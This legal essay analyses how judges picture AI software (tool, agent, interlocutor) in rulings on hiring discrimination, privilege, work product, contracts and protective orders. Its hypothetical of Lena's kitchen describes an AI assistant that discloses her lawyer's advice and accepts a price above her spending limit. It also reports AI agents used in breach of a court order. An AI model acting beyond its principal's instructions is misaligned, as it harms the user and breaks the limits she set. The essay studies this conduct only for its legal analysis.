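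Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, who later decided *Ambriz*, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers that used it. He had alleged that they delegated part of their traditional hiring work to Workday by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others. Workday replied that its software only applied the employers' criteria. Lin thought that, as Mobley described it, the software took part in the decisions. By that reasoning, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if the spreadsheet only sorted applicants by a rule the employer typed in.

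The agent here is Workday, a company with employees, money and contracts with the employers. Lin did not hold that a program can be an agent. She considered what the program did in order to describe the work Workday did for its customers, and she would presumably have reasoned the same way if Workday had employed people to read the applications. She wrote that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

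This is compatible with the Perplexity ruling, even though only one of the two vendors escaped by calling its product a tool. Liability under the hacking statute depends on who entered a computer, while liability under the discrimination statutes depends on who did the employer's hiring, which a vendor can do without entering anybody's computer.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Tippett, who studied the case law on human-resources software, says that except in *Mobley*, nobody has successfully sued a vendor for its part in employment discrimination.

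### What agency law requires

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. A company can be a person for this purpose, but a program cannot. A user may control a program, as a driver controls a car, but the program has no legal capacity to consent. The *Restatement* therefore describes computer programs, in a passage Wu quotes, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

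Courts could hold people to what their machines did long before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a customer's lapsed policy for a period in which he had already had an accident. The federal appeals court in Denver held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning fits language models poorly, since no programmer directs their particular answers. The result still makes sense, because a company that sets up a machine to send documents in its name invites people to rely on them.

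The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, uses the word agent. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knows about it. But the drafters' comments describe the electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, so the name is misleading. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

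Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal statute passed in 2000, no one can challenge a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't specify when an action is attributable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering a hundred books instead of ten, but leaves a program's own errors mostly to the general law of mistake. These gaps rarely matter when a program buys at listed prices, but they matter much more when it negotiates.

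### An assistant that agrees a price

Suppose a builder has left Lena's kitchen half finished and she is suing him. She keeps a letter of advice from her lawyer and a timeline she wrote for the lawsuit in a folder on her computer. She gives an AI assistant access to the folder and to her email, and tells it to find somebody to finish the kitchen for no more than $12,000. The assistant reads the folder and emails another builder, Omar. To explain why the work is urgent, it quotes two sentences of the lawyer's advice. Omar offers to do the job for $15,000, and the assistant accepts.

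| Picture | Is the lawyer's letter still privileged? | Must Lena pay $15,000? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes after the assistant reads it; perhaps not after the email, depending on how careful Lena was | Yes, unless Omar knew or should have known there was a mistake | Lena, who may have a claim against the provider for a defective product |
| Interlocutor | No, from the moment the assistant opens it | No clear answer, since talking to someone doesn't authorise them to make contracts | Whoever is responsible for the speaker, presumably the provider |
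| Agent | Probably, if Lena needed an agent's help and never authorised it to reveal the advice | Only if Lena gave Omar reason to think the assistant could agree to it, or accepts the deal later | Lena if the contract binds her; otherwise Omar, since the assistant has no money |

The interlocutor picture gives the strangest result for the letter. On a literal reading of *Heppner*, Lena loses the privilege when the assistant opens the file, so the email to Omar does no further harm. Yet Omar is the first human known to have read the advice, apart from Lena and the lawyer's office. A judge using either of the other pictures would focus on the email. The timeline is safer under all three pictures, because it is work product and Omar is not Lena's opponent.

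The tool and agent pictures differ less on the price than they seem to. If the assistant is a tool, the $12,000 limit is a private setting that failed, and Omar never saw it. If it is an agent, the limit restricts its actual authority, but Omar can rely on apparent authority, which is authority that Lena's own conduct reasonably led him to believe the assistant had. The assistant's own assurance that it may agree to $15,000 would not be enough. If Lena let it write from her address and sign her name, Omar would think he was dealing with Lena and could probably hold her to the deal under either picture. If it signed as "Lena's AI assistant", he would have more reason to ask her first. The signature could therefore affect the result more than the judge's picture of the software.

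If the assistant had accepted $150,000, Omar would have trouble enforcing the deal, because the law generally stops people from taking advantage of a mistake they know about. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), programs made a similar mistake by trading cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court decided who had known what by looking at what the programmer had in mind when writing the software. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at the provider had any view about the price of Lena's kitchen, so a court would do better to look at what Omar knew.

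The interlocutor picture doesn't help with the contract. A judge who applied it might conclude that Omar had made a deal with a separate being that has no money, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected that sort of argument. The judge would have to use a rule from one of the other pictures.

Lena might try to recover the extra $3,000 from the provider. Tippett explains why employers usually fail when they try this against vendors of payroll and hiring software. Courts routinely enforce contract terms that limit the vendor's liability, and the economic loss doctrine generally bars negligence suits over purely financial harm. Consumer law may give Lena some rights that a business lacks, but she would face both obstacles. A human agent who ignored her spending limit would owe her compensation. To use that rule, she would have to show that the provider was her agent, as the court in Mobley said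 Workday was the employers' agent. A company selling a general assistant probably has not agreed to act for her in buying a kitchen.

### Proposals for liability

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, courts should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with software. Their approach would make Hinderaker's question about intent unnecessary in many cases. It would also give Lena a fairly clear complaint, because a careful human assistant would not have quoted her lawyer's letter to a builder. It is less useful when an AI system makes a mistake no human would make, because there is no human standard to apply.

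Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. An agent that owns nothing can't compensate anybody, so the proposal depends on the design requirement. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that sufficiently advanced systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An agent with assets could pay Omar, but a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with almost none, as companies now do with thinly funded subsidiaries.

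Tippett's remedies don't require a theory of what software is. She would let employers claim a contribution from vendors that helped cause a violation, and would have judges refuse to enforce some contract terms that limit vendors' liability. These modest changes could also be useful for AI agents, whose providers write similar terms.

Legislators have mostly tried to keep responsibility with people and companies. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the law would not settle a case like Calo's car in the garage. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would deny AI systems legal personhood and make their owners or users responsible for harm. A US Senate bill introduced the same year by Dick Durbin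 and Josh Hawley would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs.

The European Union has already chosen the product approach. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a directive that makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI systems, liable without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss, so if Lena lived in the EU, she could not use it to recover the extra cost of her kitchen.

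## Do the comparisons decide the cases?

In the Lena's kitchen example, the judge's picture of the assistant mattered a good deal for the lawyer's letter and much less for the price. Real rulings vary in the same way. The table covers twelve of them, and its last column gives an estimate of whether each comparison was decisive. *Heppner* has two rows because Rakoff decided two questions.

| Ruling | Comparison | Legal rule | Would the result change without it? |
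|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | A tool | Lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before filing | No |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Part of a website | A business must take care that what it tells customers is accurate | No |
| *State v. Puloka* (2024) | A new technique that adds what the model "thinks" is there | Experts must generally accept a new method | Perhaps, though the risk of confusing the jury was a separate ground |
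| *In re Weber* (2024) | A witness to its own reliability | An expert's figures need a sound basis | No |
| *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) | A second listener, not a tape recorder | Nobody may secretly listen in on a call | Yes |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | A product, as far as the app's design goes | Makers are liable for defective products | Yes, for the product claims |
| Stein's order on ChatGPT logs (2026) | Information users volunteered, unlike a wiretapped call | Discovery must be relevant and proportionate | Probably not |
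| *Heppner*, privilege (2026) | A third party | Privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer | Perhaps |
| *Heppner*, work product (2026) | None | The documents must come from the lawyer or the lawyer's request | No |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) | A tool, not a person | Only disclosure to an adversary, or likely to reach one, waives work product | No |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Meta as the author of what its software generates | Section 230 covers only other people's content | Yes, though Meta later won on another ground |
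| *Morgan v. V2X* (2026) | A confidant | The same rule as in *Warner* | No |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Ninth Circuit (2026) | The user's tool | The hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer | Probably, if the judges had thought it was Perplexity's tool |

The comparison mattered in *Ambriz*, *Garcia* and *Bouck*. The legal rule in each case applies to a category, such as a product, a listener or an author, so the judge had to decide whether the software or its maker belonged in it. In *Mata*, *Moffatt* and *Warner* the rule is about what people did: whether a lawyer read the cases, whether an airline took care, or whether a litigant showed her papers to the other side. A judge can answer those questions without a good understanding of how a chatbot works. The comparison settled only part of *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Calling the Assistant a tool ruled it out as the intruder, but the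 hard part, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit*, was working out which person had done the accessing.

So judges' pictures of chatbots probably affect liability and privacy law more than they affect professional discipline. That conclusion is tentative because these rulings were chosen for having comparisons that are easy to see, which makes them an unfair sample, and because the last column is a judgment about what a judge would have done. In addition, *Ambriz*, *Garcia* and *Bouck* only allowed claims to continue.

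### Handwritten notes and a helpful friend

*Heppner* and *Warner* came out on the same day with opposite results, and commentators often attribute the difference to the judges' opposite pictures of the software. We can test this explanation by imagining each case without the software and seeing whether the results would still differ.

Under the decisions Rakoff relied on, Heppner's 31 documents would have been unprotected even if he had written them by hand. Those decisions, issued by Rakoff's appeals court in 1992 and 2003, protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" or material that would reveal a lawyer's thinking. Concessions by Heppner's lawyers ruled out both grounds. In *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the law firm Perkins Coie also reads the ruling as covering a client's undirected work "whether generated by hand or generated by AI tools".

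Warner would have kept her protection even if a person, such as a friend, had tidied up her drafts, because a friend is not an adversary. Patti cited his own 2019 ruling, made three years before ChatGPT existed, on whether someone without a lawyer can claim the protection at all.

A Massachusetts case from June 2026 is even stronger evidence that the comparison did not decide the outcome. Earl Shealy was in a dispute over the sale of a Boston gas station. He forwarded a letter from the other side to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who uploaded documents to ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply. She testified that she was merely "like a Xerox". According to Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026), Judge Squires-Lee wrote that "AI is a tool, not a person" and ordered Shealy to produce the material.

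These are nearly Patti's words, but they support the opposite result. In *Warner*, Patti reasoned that nobody discloses a secret to a tool. In *Shealy*, Squires-Lee reasoned that a tool has no "mental impressions", so its output cannot reveal a lawyer's opinions and does not qualify for the extra protection that opinions get. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney* calls this a critical consideration in the ruling. Both arguments are consistent with the same picture of ChatGPT, but Squires-Lee's inference goes too far. A photocopier has no opinions either, yet a photocopy of a lawyer's notes reveals the lawyer's opinions. A chatbot's answer to a detailed prompt from a lawyer also reveals them, which is why the judge in *Tremblay* protected lawyers' prompts. This flaw made no difference to Shealy, because no lawyer had been involved.

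### What else could explain the results

The wording of the rule explains *Warner* and *Morgan* well, but judges can disagree even when the wording is much the same. Dominguez Braswell recounts that some courts used to protect only lawyers' work, and that the drafters of the federal civil rule amended it in 1970 to cover material prepared by or for a party. She cites a 1988 decision that protected a plaintiff's diary. The Massachusetts rule also covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, and Fields had prepared the letter for Shealy, who was a party. But Squires-Lee focused on whether Fields was his "representative" and held that she was not.

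Rakoff did not apply the civil rule because his case was criminal, but the user still lost in *Shealy*, a civil case. The criminal setting could also matter because prosecutors are part of the government, and Anthropic's policy reserved the right to disclose data to government authorities. Midpage, which sells legal research software, concedes in *AI on Trial in New York* that this might make disclosure to an adversary more likely in a criminal case. That would be a good argument about waiver, but Rakoff never reached waiver of work-product protection.

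Some lawyers think the decisive fact is whether the user had a lawyer. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* says the critical distinction for courts is between people who represent themselves and represented parties who use AI without their lawyers' direction. That fits *Warner*, *Morgan*, *Heppner* and *Shealy*, but not *Tate*. The firm lists *Tate* among the protective rulings, yet the company there had lawyers and its representative used ChatGPT himself.

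The provider's terms seem to explain only some of the rulings. They were central to Rakoff's finding that Heppner's chats were not confidential, but that finding concerned privilege. On work product, ChatGPT users won in *Warner*, mostly won in *Tate* and lost in *Shealy*, and nothing suggests that differences between their accounts led to the different results.

The way lawyers and litigants describe chatbots affects what judges write. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner had told the court that she used ChatGPT as a "drafting tool", so Patti's comparison began as her argument. Patti noted that Gilbarco had no case law to support its theory of waiver, only a Law360 article that posed rhetorical questions. In *Assini*, Recchio compared using ChatGPT to "scribbling notes on a legal pad or brainstorming strategy with a colleague", and Jones Walker reports that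 the judge agreed the work was protected. Recchio evidently did not need to choose between comparing ChatGPT to a tool and comparing it to a person, since a litigant can show work product to a colleague without losing the protection.

The best explanation for all five results, including *Tate*, is that the judges disagree about what work-product protection is for. Rakoff thinks it shelters a lawyer's thinking. Squires-Lee was similarly unwilling to extend it to someone with no connection to the litigation or to Shealy's lawyers. Patti, Dominguez Braswell and Dorfman think it also shelters a party's own preparation. The disagreement is older than ChatGPT, since the 2021 ruling in *Shih*, which Rakoff rejected, was about messages to a person. Perkins Coie therefore goes too far in calling *Heppner* and *Warner* consistent applications of settled law to different facts, because the judges were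 applying old law that courts had never settled.

None of this explains the privilege ruling in *Heppner*. Because Rakoff treated Claude as a third party, he could distinguish the documents from notes that a client writes for a lawyer. A judge who pictured Claude differently would have had to look more closely at what Heppner meant to do with the documents.

### How a comparison travels

A later judge can borrow a comparison even when it did not decide the case it appeared in. The clearest example is Stein's comparison of ChatGPT users with people whose calls were secretly recorded. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he wrote that the ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests, but he also relied on the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order.

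Six weeks later Rakoff cited the decision to support the claim that AI users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to the platform. According to Pearl Cohen, Stein had ranked one group's privacy interests below another's, but the lower-ranked group can still have substantial interests. And none of the safeguards applied to Heppner. The prosecutors knew his name, had all the documents, and wanted to use them against him. Rakoff introduced the citation with "more generally", after discussing the privacy policy, so it was probably not essential to his finding.

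Rakoff's test for confidentiality also came from a case with different facts. In *United States v. Mejia* (2011), Midpage explains, a prisoner had spoken on a phone line he knew the prison was recording. The federal appeals court called the recording "the functional equivalent of the presence of a third party". A prison records calls so that staff can check them. Anthropic's policy let the company use and disclose chats, which is a weaker reason to expect that someone is listening. Midpage contrasts *Mejia* with a 2010 New Jersey case in which an employee's emails to her lawyer stayed privileged, even though she had sent them from a company laptop, because she had used her own password-protected account.

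Patti's phrase has had more influence. It was an aside, but Dominguez Braswell's summary presented it as the reason for the ruling, and Dorfman then followed both decisions in *Tate*. He had little else to rely on, since Schwegmann and Barnes report that every case the parties cited to him dated from 2026. Baker Donelson now summarises *Warner* as holding that the programs are tools, "so" using them is not a waiver. A lawyer who reads only the summaries would think the tool comparison decided the case.

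Another line that commentators quote from *Warner* comes from Warner's brief. Midpage credits the court with the observation that Gilbarco's theory would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", but Perkins Coie's account makes clear that Patti was quoting the brief and agreeing with it. Warner's argument may well be right.

Law firms have also misstated the holding in *Heppner*. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) says *Heppner* held that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection. Rakoff actually held that there was no protection to waive. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* merges the two halves of the ruling, giving the provider's possible access to the text as part of the reason both protections failed. This matters because busy judges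 and their clerks read such summaries too. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* accepts that both rulings may be correct on their own facts, but warns that the judges' categorical statements reach well beyond those facts.

Some judges are more careful. Baker Donelson reports that the court in *Tym v. Cerno* adopted the reasoning of *Morgan* "at this time and for this case only". Squires-Lee found her case "more akin to" *Heppner*, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), but she at least checked whether both cases involved a represented party acting without direction from a lawyer.

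Citations show which comparisons are available to judges, but they are weak evidence that a comparison persuaded anyone. A judge who has already decided to protect a litigant's chats will cite *Warner* because it reached that result. By July 2026, no appeals court had reviewed any of the privilege and work-product rulings, so the borrowed reasoning had not been tested on appeal.

### Experiments on metaphor and blame

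An experiment can separate the effect of a comparison from the judge's other reasons, because the researcher can change only the comparison. In the best-known one, *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, with the same statistics. Those who read "beast" were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to recommend police and prisons. Few of them named the metaphor as an influence when asked. Even so, most of those who read "virus" also chose law-and-order policies, according to the review by the Institute for Law & AI.

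In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to repeat the result in four experiments with similar texts, adding a version with no metaphor, and found that the metaphor did not affect people's choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion of the policies on offer had shifted since their first studies, and they found the effect again after adjusting for this. A single metaphor can probably sometimes move opinion a little, but the effect seems to depend on how the researcher words the choices.

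Research on AI and blame is closer to the subject. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the making of an AI-generated picture in two ways, one treating the software as a tool and the other as an agent. Readers of the tool version assigned more of the responsibility to the artist. A critic of humanlike language would predict this, since the user seems to have done less when the software sounds more like a person.

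But humanlike design doesn't always have that effect. In an earlier driving-simulator study, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz and colleagues put people in a self-driving car and staged a crash that was another driver's fault. People blamed the self-driving car more than people in an ordinary simulated car blamed theirs, but they blamed it less if it had a name and a voice, apparently because they trusted it more. Lawyers for Character.AI and for a bereaved parent could each use these findings.

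These studies are hard to apply to judges. The participants were mostly members of the public who read a few lines or had one short experience, and heard no argument. A judge reads briefs from two sides, which usually offer competing comparisons, and has to fit the result to a rule and give reasons. That process could weaken a metaphor's effect, or it could hide the effect, because a judge can write a respectable legal reason for a conclusion that a metaphor suggested.

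Experiments with real judges suggest that their training protects them in some ways, but that they can still be swayed by something they have good reason to ignore. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges, the rank that Patti and Dominguez Braswell hold. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that a badly injured man's case was worth less than $75,000. They then awarded him about 29 percent less than the other judges did, although the $75,000 figure should have been irrelevant.

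More encouragingly, Dan Kahan and colleagues found in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016) that judges' politics made little difference when they interpreted statutes, even though the judges disagreed along political lines about the dangers of marijuana and climate change, much as the public did. If this carries over to chatbots, a judge's training should help more with what "waiver" means than with what happens to a message after the user presses enter. A folk model would cause mistakes about the second question. But this is an inference from studies of political disagreement. A direct test would give judges the facts of *Heppner*, describe Claude to half as drafting software and to the other half as a conversational assistant, and compare the rulings.

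### What would help

Better evidence would be the most direct remedy. To decide whether Heppner's chats were confidential, Rakoff had a published privacy policy and the answers Claude generated when prosecutors questioned it. He cited no evidence about Heppner's own account. A short sworn statement from an Anthropic engineer could have covered whether the company was training on those chats, how long it kept them, and which staff could open them. Federal judges can also appoint their own experts. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the parties' analogies did less to settle the appeal than a description of which computer contacts which.

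But expert evidence costs money, and many of the people in these cases have no lawyer. The evidence would also have been wasted in *Warner*, where no fact about ChatGPT's design could have changed the result. A judge can avoid the expense by first checking whether the legal rule depends on how the system works. Conway did something similar in *Garcia*, at no cost, by asking the companies to explain how a chatbot resembles a film.

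Judges can also learn about the technology before a case arrives. The Federal Judicial Center published an introduction to AI for federal judges in 2023. It also produces the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the National Academies, which judges consult on subjects from DNA to statistics. The manual's fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, added a chapter on AI. The chapter is most useful to a judge deciding whether an expert's method is reliable, as in *Puloka*. It is less likely to help with rulings on privilege and discovery, because judges often make them quickly, on written argument, without thinking of them as scientific questions. Rakoff, Patti and Dominguez Braswell all ruled within about three months of the new edition, and none cited it.

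General education is also limited because the important facts are often specific to one account on one date. A judge can learn from a manual that providers sometimes train models on conversations, but not whether Anthropic trained on Heppner's. Knowledge doesn't prevent weak comparisons either. Newsom had read technical papers before he likened repeated answers from one model to a survey of the public.

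Courts can rely less on comparisons by writing rules about what a system does with information. Protective orders differ in whether they do this. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* quotes a 2025 order from Minnesota, in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, that forbids anyone to upload confidential data to "any generative artificial intelligence platform". This rule is easy to follow, but it depends on a label. It applies equally to a chatbot that deletes everything immediately and one that trains on everything, and it doesn't mention an ordinary file-sharing service whose owner trains models on customers' files. The clause in *Morgan* also applies only to AI platforms, but it distinguishes between the two chatbots because it depends on what the provider may do with the text.

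The Kansas order in *Jeffries* is somewhere in between. It distinguishes open tools from closed ones, but Baker Donelson reports that the court's reasons concerned the data: nobody can practically take back text once a company has trained a model on it, some of the material fell under European privacy law, and some concerned the security of critical infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* observes that courts can impose such controls before settling the questions about privilege and waiver. That is an advantage because a protective order deals with the risk in advance, while a court ruling on waiver has to decide afterwards what a person gave up.

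Rules like these have drawbacks. They are longer, users have to read contracts to obey them, and the accounts that comply tend to be the expensive ones. The rules also still need interpretation. The dispute in *Airbnb v. Tillman* was about the verb "submit", so a definition of AI would not have resolved it.

Agents will probably make this kind of drafting more important. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, an employer accused a former employee of taking its trade secrets and obtained a temporary order barring him and his new company from using its information, or AI tools built with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in July a magistrate judge in California found that he and the company had violated the order by continuing to operate AI agents they had developed with the information or that still had access to it. The former employee argued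 that only his own affirmative conduct counted, but the judge disagreed. Because the order covered the use of the information, the judge could enforce it without deciding whether an agent is more like a tool or an employee.
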